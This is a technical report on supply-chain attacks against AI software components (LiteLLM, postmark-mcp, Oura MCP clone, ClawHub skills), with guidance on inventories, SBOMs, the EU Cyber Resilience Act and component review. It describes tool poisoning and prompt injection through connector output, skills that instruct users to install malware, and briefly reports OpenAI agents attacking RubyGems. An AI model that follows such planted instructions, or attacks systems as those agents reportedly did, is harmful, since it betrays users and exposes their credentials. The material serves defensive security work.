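Both LiteLLM attacks were discovered far sooner than the older ones. In March a bug in the malware exposed it, much as slow logins exposed the XZ backdoor. SolarWinds' intruders were spies who needed to stay hidden, whereas LiteLLM's attackers wanted credentials, which their malware copied as soon as it ran. Discovery after 80 minutes therefore protected only people who hadn't yet installed the malware.

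The SolarWinds attackers selected their victims by hand and hacked under 1% of exposed customers. That ratio shouldn't be applied to LiteLLM, where the malware stole automatically from every machine it ran on. Codecov is a better precedent, because its altered script also sent off whatever credentials it found.

Slow updating left organisations open to Log4Shell for years, but it also kept XZ's backdoor and LiteLLM's malware off many machines. Waiting a few days before installing SolarWinds Orion updates would have made no difference, because the backdoor went unnoticed for months.

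### Eighteen compromises by root cause

According to the XZ timeline, written in April 2024, the attack was apparently the first serious one known on widely used open-source software. Eighteen months later, Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, surveyed 18 compromises from 2024 and 2025, including XZ, to find out how each attacker first got in (*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, Valsorda, 2025).

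| Root cause | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | A fake message tricked a maintainer into giving up login details |
| Unsafe pipeline trigger | 5 | A stranger's contribution or comment set off a pipeline that had the project's own privileges |
| Exposed long-lived credential | 2, and 3 uncertain | The attacker found or stole a token that stayed valid |
| Handover of control | 2, and 1 uncertain | The attacker was given or sold the project |
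| Impersonation of Dependabot | 1 | The attacker posed as GitHub's update robot, which the pipeline trusted |
| Reuse of an abandoned name | 1 | The attacker registered an expired domain or an old user name |

The rows add up to 20 because two cases appear twice. In one of the phishing cases, it isn't clear that the attack succeeded.

Most of the pipeline cases involved a GitHub setting called `pull_request_target`, which starts a privileged pipeline when anyone proposes a change to the code. In several cases the attacker wrote text that the pipeline ran as a command, and in others the pipeline ran the attacker's code directly. In all five pipeline cases, the attacker then stole a long-lived credential and used it to extend the attack. Including these five, stolen or exposed long-lived credentials played a part in at least seven, and perhaps ten, of the 18 compromises.

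Valsorda's survey includes only the cases that could be found, and several of the causes it lists are guesses because the projects published little about how the attackers got in. In April 2026 Valsorda reclassified one case, a chain of attacks on GitHub automation tools, from handover of control to unsafe pipeline triggers. The survey leaves out packages that were malicious from the start, such as those whose names imitate popular ones. It shows which causes recur but is too small and selective to show how common each is. Its main advice, such as logging in with passkeys to resist phishing, is for maintainers, and someone choosing a package usually can't tell whether its maintainers follow it.

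Both LiteLLM attacks fit the survey's categories. The October attack began with an accidentally exposed credential. The March attack began with a weakness at Trivy, the hijacked scanner, and LiteLLM's permanent publishing token let it spread. The survey includes one AI library, Ultralytics, which recognises objects in images. Its attackers entered through an unsafe pipeline trigger and later attacked again with a stolen PyPI token. Non-AI tools, such as Kong's software for routing network traffic, were compromised through the same kind of trigger.

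### What is new about AI components

There is strong evidence that attackers get into AI components in the same ways they get into other software. The group behind the March attack doesn't seem to have been looking for AI software in particular. According to Datadog, the group's campaign had already gone through Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and the security company Checkmarx when it reached LiteLLM. Three days later it hit telnyx, a package for telephone services. Within the same few weeks, attackers also modified Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests with 100 million downloads a week (Cisco Talos, 2026). The March malware also searched for ordinary files. Willison's list of them includes folders for nine cryptocurrencies but none specific to an AI tool.

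Automatic updating spread the malware, as it would have for any popular package. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8 in 46 minutes, over six times as many as any safe version. About 71% came through pip, which normally installs the newest version allowed. Safe downloads came more often from people who used uv, a newer installer, with a lock file that records the exact versions to install. But 8,901 downloads of the malicious version also came through uv, so changing installers wasn't enough.

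The use of fake accounts also has a precedent. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how hundreds of bots flooded the public warning on GitHub and the project owner's account then closed it. In the XZ case, accounts with no other history had lobbied Debian to adopt the infected version.

The real difference with AI deployments may be what an attacker can do after getting in, or without getting in at all. The most common argument concerns keys. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, says that LiteLLM's attacker compromised one package and "got the keys to everything". That was largely true of Codecov's attacker in 2021 as well. Trend Micro points out more specifically that LiteLLM sits between developers and nearly every major model provider. Its gateway therefore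 adds model keys to those an ordinary server holds, and the October malware did look for them. The evidence supports a difference of degree.

Hosted tools are harder to assess. The operator of a hosted MCP server can change what it does without publishing a release, so users have no new version to notice or refuse. Older software had this problem too. Attackers changed Codecov's script at its usual address, and in a case from Valsorda's survey, an attacker bought polyfill.io, a domain from which websites loaded code. But in both cases the code reached the user's side, where someone could compute its hash. A hosted tool's code stays on the operator's computers, so customers can inspect only its descriptions and responses. None of the incidents compared here began with a silent change to a hosted AI tool, so we can't tell from them how often attackers exploit this loss of control.

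Automated builds have long chosen the newest version of a package without a person deciding, and coding agents can now choose the package too. Neither LiteLLM attack depended on an agent's bad choice. LiteLLM did, however, give its coding agents too much power by letting them use the owner's token. Giving a program too much power is an old mistake, but agents create many new occasions to make it. Agents can also carry out attacks themselves. Willison (2026) highlights a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, in May 2026.

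The clearest difference in kind is that text returned by a connector can steer the model. Log4Shell is the nearest precedent, since it also let an outsider's text act as a command. But Log4j didn't need to treat log messages as commands to do its job, so its maintainers could remove that behavior by changing the code. A language model has to interpret the text it receives to be useful, and that text may contain both the information a user wants and an attacker's instructions. Updating the connector can't remove this problem, and even a genuine connector can deliver a malicious email. Checking a component's code and origin therefore can't make its output safe to act on, though the incidents compared here don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

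## Listing the components and working out what each one can reach

In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for calling the models of the French company Mistral AI. When imported, it stole credentials from the machine. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, so its users had reason to worry, but it makes those requests directly and never installs the package. A team that had listed every installed package and version could have looked up whether it was affected, while one that had listed only "Mistral" couldn't have told.

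A list like this shows whether a component is present. The team also has to work out how much damage the component could do, which depends on where it runs and which credentials it can read there.

### Collecting the components

No single tool finds every kind of component, so a team has to search in several places.

Libraries are the easiest components to find. A project's dependency file names the packages its developers chose, and a lock file adds the transitive dependencies and exact versions. But these files list what should be on a machine, and somebody may have installed another package by hand, or the machine may still run last month's version. Using the package installer to list what is on the machine is safer. For example, pip can print every package in an environment, however it got there.

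A container image also includes operating system packages that a Python dependency file doesn't list, so the team should scan the finished image. The team should also record the image's hash as well as its label, because a list with only the label `main-stable` would have looked the same before and after LiteLLM's October attack.

Editor extensions and skills for coding agents usually sit in personal folders on developers' laptops, where a scan of the company's servers won't find them. MCP servers are often listed in a settings file, but the file's name varies between applications, so searching for one name isn't enough. For a local server, the team should also check whether the start command names a version. If it doesn't, the command may fetch a newer release the next time it runs.

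Model files are harder to find because a program may refer to a model only by a name somewhere in its source code. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them in 5,040 repositories. The count doesn't measure how many projects were in danger, because the most common model was a test model and a flagged model does no harm if nobody loads it.

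The study also found that some programs pass a model's name straight to the function that loads it. Others first store the name in a variable or send it through a helper function, so a person reading only the loading line can't see which model it loads. A code search can miss names in configuration files, and the researchers consider their counts a likely lower bound. A team should therefore also look for downloaded model files on its disks and record their hashes. None of the recurring code patterns in the study included a check that the file was the expected one.

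Hosted apps can be found through the accounts they connect to, since they leave nothing on the company's machines. Administrators of a mail or code-hosting service can usually see which outside apps employees have approved and what each is allowed to do.

### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a piece of software, in a format that other programs can read. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. A supplier can give customers an SBOM with each release, and a customer's security tools can compare it with public lists of vulnerabilities.

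CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from 13 other countries, sets out 17 fields. Nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when and with which tool. The other eight give each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, hash, hashing method and relationship to other components.

The previous edition, from 2021, asked only for top-level dependencies, the ones a product uses directly. The new edition asks for transitive dependencies at every depth, which would have helped organisations find Log4j. It also asks authors to mark missing information as either unknown or deliberately withheld, so that customers can tell an incomplete entry from a complete one.

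None of the 17 fields records where a component runs, which credentials it can read, which networks it can contact or who is responsible for it. The supplier usually can't know these things, because they depend on how each customer installs the product. A customer who files the supplier's SBOM without adding this information knows what is in the product but not what an attacker could do with it. For developers' laptops, the SBOM itself is missing, because no supplier writes one for the mixture of extensions and scripts that one person has collected.

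The format works poorly for hosted services because their operators may change the software many times a day. CISA warns that a new list for every change could overwhelm both the operator and the customer.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance in May on what an SBOM for an AI system should add. Its elements cover the models and their training, the datasets, the infrastructure and the security controls. Data flow is the most useful element for working out what a component can reach, and it includes the outside services a system calls and the direction in which information moves. The guidance has no element for the credentials the system holds.

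The group also considered adding a separate element for how much an AI system can decide by itself. It decided against this, though it acknowledged that the information could help people assess the impact of a compromise. The decision leaves out an important difference between mail assistants, because one that drafts replies for a person can have the same models, libraries and data flows as one that sends them unsupervised.

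### How complete the lists are

SBOM tools miss components even in ordinary software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a benchmark in which tool-generated lists consistently contained fewer components than the reference data, and it covers research into whether different tools agree about the same project. A team that relies on one tool should at least compare its output with the packages on a running machine.

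Lists for AI models have much larger gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to generate lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool also scores each list out of 100, and the average score was 54.

That score makes the lists look more informative than they are. A fifth of the points are for required fields such as a serial number, and every list received all of those points. The average score for model documentation was under 20%. About 39% of the lists named a dataset and 73% named a licence. Only 211 contained a meaningful description of the model, and none recorded the model's level of autonomy.

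The tool probably causes some of the gaps. Nearly every list scored exactly 40% in the metadata category, and tens of thousands of model authors are unlikely to have independently left out the same information. Someone who generates such a list today can reliably identify the model but gets little information for judging it.

Once a team has listed its components' versions, it can check them for known vulnerabilities. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for 52 open-source language models. They read the import statements in each project's code and found 482 packages, 94 of which belong to Python's standard library. For projects that had a dependency file, they then checked the versions it allowed against the security company Snyk's vulnerability database.

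Of the 33 projects with a dependency file, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Across these files, 23.2% of the version requirements were affected. The researchers counted a flexible requirement, such as "version 4 or later", as affected if any version in the range was vulnerable, even though pip would normally install the newest one. This probably inflates the 28.5% rate for flexible requirements, but it doesn't affect the 19.8% rate for requirements that name one exact version.

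These figures measure exposure, and a vulnerability may not matter if the project never uses the faulty part of the package. On the other hand, the study largely leaves out transitive dependencies, because import statements reveal only the packages that a project's own code uses. The study also covers model developers' repositories, many of them several years old, and companies that run AI systems may do better or worse.

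Liu and colleagues also found that half of the vulnerabilities became public more than 56 months after the first affected release, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities, so this figure reflects those three packages more than AI software as a whole. Still, such delays mean that checking a component list against a vulnerability database can't rule out flaws that nobody has reported yet.

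Severity figures vary even more with the choice of packages. About 35% of the vulnerabilities in Liu and colleagues' data were high or critical in severity. *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes* puts the share at 62%, based on 719 vulnerabilities that became public between 2019 and 2024 in 93 libraries related to language models. Neither number is a good estimate for a particular company's software.

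### Working out what a component can reach

Packages in the same process share its permissions, so a team can work out once what the process can reach and apply the answer to every package inside it. Investigating every package separately would take far too long, and most don't need it. For each process, the team should record four things.

The team first records which machine the process runs on and which user account it runs under. It then lists the credentials available to that account, including any in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), in files it can read, or available to the machine on request from a cloud provider. The list should give each credential's location and permissions but never its value, because a list that included the values would be a convenient target for thieves.

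Next, the team lists the networks the process can contact. Unless someone has restricted its access, the process can normally reach the whole internet and whatever part of the company's network the machine is on. Finally, the team names an owner who can update or remove the component and, for each credential, someone who knows how to revoke it. Codecov lacked this information when it had to replace its keys in 2021.

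An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone installs another component. A build pipeline can produce a new component list for every release, but somebody has to repeat the checks on laptops, permissions and hosted apps. A small team that can't cover everything should start with the machines that hold the most powerful credentials.

### A support assistant with 12 secrets

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' mail. It is a single Python process on a rented cloud server, and nobody has restricted what it can do. The server holds 12 secrets:

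- four model-provider keys
- a cloud role, which lets the server use the company's cloud account
- a database password
- a code repository token
- a publishing token for the company's public Python package
- two account tokens, one for mail and one for support tickets
- an SSH key for logging in to other servers
- a token for the company's Kubernetes cluster

The model keys, the database password and the two account tokens are in environment variables. Python lets any code in the process read these variables, and a single line can copy all seven.

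The repository token, publishing token, SSH key and cluster token are in files that the assistant's user account can read. When a package tries to open one of them, the operating system checks which account the package is running under but not which package it is, so even a PDF reader running under the assistant's account can open them.

That leaves the cloud role, which isn't stored on the server. Programs there request temporary credentials from the cloud provider at a fixed internal address. Any package that can make a web request can do the same, as the malware in LiteLLM's October release did.

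Every package in the process, including transitive dependencies that the company's developers have never heard of, can therefore read all 12 secrets. Moving the secrets to a separate password store wouldn't change this by itself, because the assistant would still need permission to fetch them and any package inside it could use that permission. LiteLLM applied the same reasoning after the mistralai attack when it advised anyone who had installed and imported the malicious version to treat every secret on the machine as compromised.

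Part of the company's finished inventory might look like this:

| Component | Where it runs | Credentials it can read | Networks it can contact | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF reader, a transitive dependency | Inside the assistant's process | All 12 | Internet and company network | Support software team |
| Ticket connector, a local MCP server | Own process, same user account | All 12 | Internet and company network | Support software team |
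| Coding agent's skill | A developer's laptop | That developer's keys and saved logins | Internet and company network | Nobody yet |
| Note-taking app | Its supplier's computers | Its token for employees' calendars | Unknown | Sales team |

Like other local MCP servers, the connector inherits this access even though it runs in its own process. The "nobody yet" and "unknown" entries are worth keeping because they show what the company needs to find out next.

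Some of the 12 secrets open a single service, while others open systems that contain more secrets. To rank them, the company can follow each one to the systems it opens, note any credentials stored there, and repeat the process with those credentials until it finds no new ones. The ranking below assumes the broad permissions that a hurried installation might leave in place.

| Rank | Secret | What it opens | What that can lead to |
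|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud role | Cloud storage and the company's password store | Credentials for most other company systems |
| 2 | Cluster token | Every program on the cluster | The secrets of all those programs |
| 3 | Code repository token | Source code and the build pipeline | The pipeline's secrets and control of future releases |
| 4 | Publishing token | The company's public package | The machines of people who install it |
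| 5 | SSH key | Other servers | The secrets on those servers |
| 6 | Mail token | The support mailbox | Accounts whose password-reset messages arrive there |
| 7 | Ticket token | Support tickets | Passwords that people have pasted into them |
| 8 | Database password | Customer and order records | Usually no further systems |
| 9–12 | Model-provider keys | Paid use of models | Usually a bill and no further systems |

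This ranking measures onward access, not harm. The database password comes eighth, but losing the customer records might cost the company more than any other loss. The publishing token is hard to rank because most of the damage would fall on outsiders, as it did when attackers stole LiteLLM's in March.

Permissions can reverse the order. The cloud role would drop to the bottom if it could only write log entries, and the repository token would expose almost nothing if it could only read one public repository. An entry with just "GitHub token" is therefore of little use, because it omits the token's permissions.

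Tracing secrets can also reveal systems that nobody associated with the assistant. Suppose the build pipeline stores a password for the billing system. The assistant never contacts billing, but a malicious PDF reader could use the repository token to change the pipeline, obtain that password and get into the billing system.

The inventory also shows which secrets are unnecessary. Answering mail doesn't require publishing Python packages or logging in to other servers, so the company can remove at least the publishing token and the SSH key before it considers how to confine the process.

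### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to do some of this work. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its main duties start later.

| Duty | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Article 14 | 11 September 2026 |
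| Take due care that third-party components, including open-source ones, don't make the product insecure | Article 13 | 11 December 2027 |
| Draw up a machine-readable SBOM covering at least the top-level dependencies | Annex I, Part II | 11 December 2027 |

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Once the December 2027 rules apply, manufacturers that find a vulnerability in someone else's component must also tell its maintainer.

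The legal minimum for an SBOM is weaker than CISA's because it covers only top-level dependencies. A list limited to those would have missed Log4j in most of the packages that Log4Shell affected. The manufacturer keeps the SBOM in its technical documentation and doesn't have to publish it, so a customer who wants a copy should ask for one in the contract.

The EU changed some related law in 2026 but did not move these dates. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) amends the AI Act and an aviation regulation. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, it includes a provision on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, and that provision has applied since 2 August. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), updated on the day the reporting duty began, still gives December 2027 for the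 full product rules. A separate proposal would let companies report incidents under several EU laws through a single entry point. Governments were still negotiating its cybersecurity provisions in June, according to a Council of the European Union paper.

Many of the people who write or use AI components fall outside the Act. It doesn't cover developers who publish open-source software without any commercial activity. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, stewards have to report only to the extent that they are involved in developing a product. The Act also exempts products for national security and defence, and products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and cars.

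A purely hosted service is generally outside the Act too, unless it is a remote part of a product and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The providers of many MCP servers and note-taking apps that a company connects to its accounts may therefore have no duty under the Act to list their components.

The Act also does not apply to a company that only uses software, so the company in the example has no duties under it while it runs the assistant for its own customer service. If it began selling the assistant in the EU as a program for other companies to install, it would become a manufacturer. The reporting duty would then apply from the first sale, and the other two duties from December 2027.

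## Reviewing a component before adopting it

Suppose that in mid-September 2025 the company wants its support assistant to send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. A developer searches npm and finds an MCP server called `postmark-mcp`. The package is real, and its publisher turned it into malware on 17 September, so it is a good test of what each step of a review can catch.

The steps below run roughly from quickest to slowest. Looking up a publisher takes minutes, while reading a component's code can take days, so it makes sense to look for easy reasons to reject a component first.

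### Is it needed, and who publishes it?

A reviewer should first ask whether the company needs the component. Postmark has a documented interface for sending mail, and a developer could write a short function that calls it directly. Attackers can't reach the company through a component it never installed, so this step prevents even problems that every later check would miss. But the company then has to maintain the function, and its own developers make mistakes too. Writing a replacement is rarely realistic for something as large as a gateway.

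If the company needs the component, the reviewer finds out who publishes it. The safest way is to follow the link to the package in the supplier's documentation, because anyone can register a plausible package name. Postmark said after the attack that it had never published its MCP server on npm. Its official server was on GitHub, and an unrelated developer had copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name.

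Checking the developer's reputation would have made what Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, called the first malicious MCP server found in real use look safe. According to Koi, the developer used a real name, had legitimate projects on GitHub and released 15 versions that worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer.

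Nobody knows how much mail the developer collected. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day but was open that this was a guess. It assumed that 1,500 weekly downloads represented about 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email security company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total.

Names can also mislead when a supplier does publish on npm. An official package may have a scope, a prefix that shows which account owns it, but anyone can register the same name without the prefix. In June 2026 someone did this with the official MCP server for the Postgres database. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, reports that the unprefixed package ran a script on installation and sent out data including the computer's name.

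Checking the publisher doesn't help when attackers take over the legitimate publisher, as they did twice with LiteLLM. It is also less useful for the many MCP servers that independent developers write for someone else's product, because there may be no official version to look for.

### Does the package match its source?

People usually read a project's code on GitHub but install a package or release archive that somebody built from it. A reviewer can download the archive without installing it, unpack it and compare its files with the source code for the same version. Any file that appears only in the archive needs an explanation.

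A fake connector for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, shows why reviewing a component is worth the effort. Tomek Korbak, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote the original MCP server, which lets a model read the user's sleep data. According to *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the AI security company Straiker, a criminal operation known as SmartLoader copied the server and used at least five fake GitHub accounts to make the project look popular. SmartLoader then published a malicious copy and got it listed on MCP Market, a directory of MCP servers.

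The copy's source code matched Korbak's. The malware was in `resource.txt`, an extra file in the release archive, and it installed a program that steals saved passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Someone who read the code on GitHub and glanced at the list of contributors would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the archive with the source would have exposed the extra file. A careful check of the publisher might also have worked, because the criminals had left Korbak off the list of contributors.

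The comparison takes more work when archives legitimately contain generated files, which helped the XZ backdoor escape notice. Some registries offer a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build system produced a package, and this can save a reviewer from comparing files by hand. But an attestation doesn't prove that a package is safe, as LiteLLM's signed October release showed. Neither method finds hostile code in the public source, and neither works for a hosted MCP server, because customers never receive the server's code.

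### What permissions does it ask for?

Next, the reviewer compares the access the component requests with what it is supposed to do. Hosted apps usually list their permissions on a consent screen, so it is easy to notice a note-taking tool that requests permission to send mail. For a package, the reviewer should also look for scripts that run during installation, like the one in the fake Postgres server.

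Reviewing requested permissions catches excessive requests but misses abuse of a permission the component needs. Nobody would have questioned a mail connector's request to send mail, and `postmark-mcp` needed no other permission to copy every message.

Local components are harder to judge because they often run without requesting any permissions, so the reviewer has to check the inventory to see what their user account can reach. Skills for AI agents have the same problem. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent that uses it. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to.

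### What do scanners report?

A vulnerability scanner compares a component's version with lists of known flaws, while a malware scanner looks for hostile behaviour. *postmark-mcp*, a report by the security company ReversingLabs on version 1.0.18 of the package of that name, lists "No known vulnerabilities detected" on the same page as four malware findings. A team that used only a vulnerability scanner would have got a clean result for a package that was stealing its email.

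Malicious packages also take time to appear on public lists. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the entry for `postmark-mcp`, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

Skills are especially hard to scan because the attack may be written in plain English. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is a marketplace for its skills. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. In 335 of them, the instructions told users to install malware presented as a "prerequisite."

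Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* reports that most of the skills in this campaign contained no obviously harmful code. The malware often came in a password-protected ZIP file, which a scanner normally can't open. A person reading the instructions would have been more likely to spot the problem, because a skill that summarises YouTube videos has little reason to need such a file.

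By 16 February, Koi (2026) had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, some of which posed as security scanners. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8% even though the number of malicious skills had more than doubled. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender, another security company, found about 17% of the skills it analysed in the marketplace's first weeks to be malicious. The marketplace was growing so fast that these figures may all have been accurate when the companies collected them.

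### Who signs off?

Somebody has to weigh the results and accept the remaining risk. The person responsible for the credentials the component could reach is a better choice than the developer who wants it, because the developer needs it to finish their work and has less reason to be careful. For a connector that would inherit all 12 of the support assistant's secrets, the company might also want approval from a security engineer. For a text-formatting library in a test program with no credentials, the developer's own approval is probably enough.

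The approval should record the exact version and its hash, the permissions granted, the person responsible and the changes that would require another review. Approval can stop a component that nobody will take responsibility for, but it doesn't find flaws by itself. If developers have to wait weeks for an answer, they may install the component without asking.

### A census of the public MCP registry

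Scanners produce false alarms, and a reviewer needs to know roughly how many. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan measured this for the official public registry of MCP servers, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code from GitHub for 14,353 of them (about two-thirds) and searched it for 31 text patterns that suggest one of eight security problems. The scanner flagged at least one problem in 15.2% of them and a high-severity problem in 11.1%.

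Kraishan then labelled 414 cases by hand: 294 scanner findings (42 for each of the seven problems the scanner had found) and 120 files in which it had found nothing. Only 56% of the findings were real. The share was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version but 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's input run as a command on the server. A text pattern can recognise a missing version number, but someone has to follow input through the rest of the program to tell whether it ever reaches a command.

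Kraishan corrected for false positives by multiplying the share of servers flagged for each problem by the share of checked findings that were real. For command injection, 7 of the 42 checked findings were real, which reduced the rate from 1.06% of servers to 0.18%.

| Problem | Severity | Servers flagged | Real findings out of 42 | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper access controls | High | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
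| Dependency without a fixed version | Low | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | Medium | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | High | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Broader permissions than needed | Medium | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Unsafe handling of secrets | Medium | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Passes a user's credential on to another service | High | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
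| Hidden instructions in a tool's description | High | 0% | None to check | None |

The corrected high-severity rate is about 7.6%, close to the sum of the rates for the three high-severity problems the scanner found, because few servers had more than one. Missing access controls account for most of it, so a reviewer with little time should check how the server accepts connections before looking for rarer problems. Determining how many of these servers are exposed requires a scan of live servers, because source code can't show it.

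One person did all the labelling, so we can't know how often a second reader would have disagreed. Kraishan reduced this risk with written rules and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. The samples are also small, so the true share of real findings for command injection could plausibly be from 8% to 31%. Even a real finding is only a risky pattern in the code, and Kraishan didn't test whether an attacker could exploit it.

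The corrected rates may be too low because they don't include problems the scanner missed. Two of the 120 files without findings contained a real problem, in both cases a credential passed to another service. Kraishan describes this 1.7% miss rate as small, but the scanner read almost 249,000 files. If the 120 were typical, it missed problems in several thousand others, though an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain.

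In the census, Kraishan also tested whether GitHub stars could substitute for review. A server's star count had almost no correlation with its number of findings. High-severity findings were most common in the second-least popular tenth of servers (18.6%) and least common in the most popular tenth (7.5%), with no steady trend between them.

Among otherwise similar servers, the odds of a high-severity finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with no stars. But popular servers also tend to have more code, and servers with more code had more findings. A reviewer can't separate these two effects from the star count alone. Recent maintenance and a declared licence did not help predict which servers had high-severity findings.

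### Why the census found no poisoned tools

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. Although it is the most discussed attack on MCP, the scanner found no cases of it. Malicious connectors and skills have been found elsewhere, but those attacks worked differently and were in places the census didn't search.

The publisher of `postmark-mcp` added a line of ordinary code, and the Oura clone included a malware file. Neither attack had to deceive a model. In both cases, the malicious code was in the files that people installed. Kraishan scanned source code on GitHub, where the Oura clone looked clean. The ClawHub attackers used deceptive text, but in skills, which the MCP registry doesn't list. The census also describes August 2026, almost a year after the developer of `postmark-mcp` deleted it from npm.

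The result of zero is also weaker than it looks, because the scanner could search for hidden instructions only where it found tool descriptions in the code, which was in 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Kraishan calculates that at most about 0.03% of the servers could contain openly worded poisoning, but this assumes that every server was checked. Counting only the repositories with readable descriptions raises the limit to about 0.09%. That is still low, but the scanner could have missed instructions with disguised wording.

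*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found much more tool poisoning, in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Kraishan argues that published rates of MCP security problems may differ as much because of the detectors as because of the servers. Without hand-checked findings from the earlier study, it is hard to say how many of the servers it flagged were actually poisoned.

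Tool poisoning can work even if it is rare. Huang and colleagues tested seven applications that connect to MCP servers, and five of them didn't check tool descriptions for malicious instructions. They also describe a benchmark in which poisoned descriptions succeeded in up to 72.8% of attempts, depending on the model. Reading a connector's tool descriptions is quick, so a reviewer should do it despite the low numbers in the census.

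### Why a clean review expires

A reviewer could have read every line of `postmark-mcp` 1.0.15 and correctly found nothing wrong, but that approval would have been out of date as soon as the company installed version 1.0.16. Deleting the package from npm didn't help existing users, because their installed copies kept working.

In the census of connectors, 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version changed their description, packages or network addresses between versions. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had changed their description, and some of those edits may have been harmless, such as typo fixes.

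A new address for a hosted server is more serious, because users' requests then go to a different computer under the same name. This happened with 370 servers, or 4.2%. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Poorly run projects may be more likely to have both, so the changes are a warning sign but not necessarily a cause.

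Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry does not record tool definitions, so a server could gain a tool that deletes files without any change to its registry entry.

When approving a component, the reviewer should save a copy of the tool descriptions, the server's address and the package's hash, so that software can later compare them with the current ones. Changes of address are rare enough for a person to investigate each one. Alerts about every reworded description would be far more frequent, and people would soon start ignoring them. It is more practical to require a new review when a connector adds a tool, asks for another permission or changes owner. A lock file can hold a package at the approved version, but nothing comparable exists for a hosted server.

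### Model files that run code when loaded

Model files need a separate check because their danger depends partly on the program that loads them. The same file may run an attacker's code in one program and be harmless in another that doesn't execute code stored in the file.

In their October 2026 study of 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models, Nguyen and colleagues examined how programs load the models. They searched public code for the models' names and traced how 1,156 Python files from 817 projects used those names. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model with a function that could trigger the type of flaw reported for it. In 553 of them, the code did not use a safeguard against that flaw.

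In 533 of these cases, the flaw could allow code to run while the program unpacked the file. About half, 272, used a convenient loading function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard, such as `pipeline` in the Transformers library. In the other 261, a safeguard existed but the developer had left it out or switched it off. The remaining 20 cases involved flaws that take effect when the model runs. The researchers also found 48 places where developers set `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows code from the model's repository to run.

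The researchers looked only at models that a scanner had already flagged, and scanners make mistakes, so the figure of 553 out of 554 doesn't show that almost every program loads models dangerously. They also read the programs without running them and counted a safeguard as missing if the code didn't mention it. Recent versions of PyTorch, a common library for running models, apply its main safeguard by default, so some of the 261 programs may be safe in practice.

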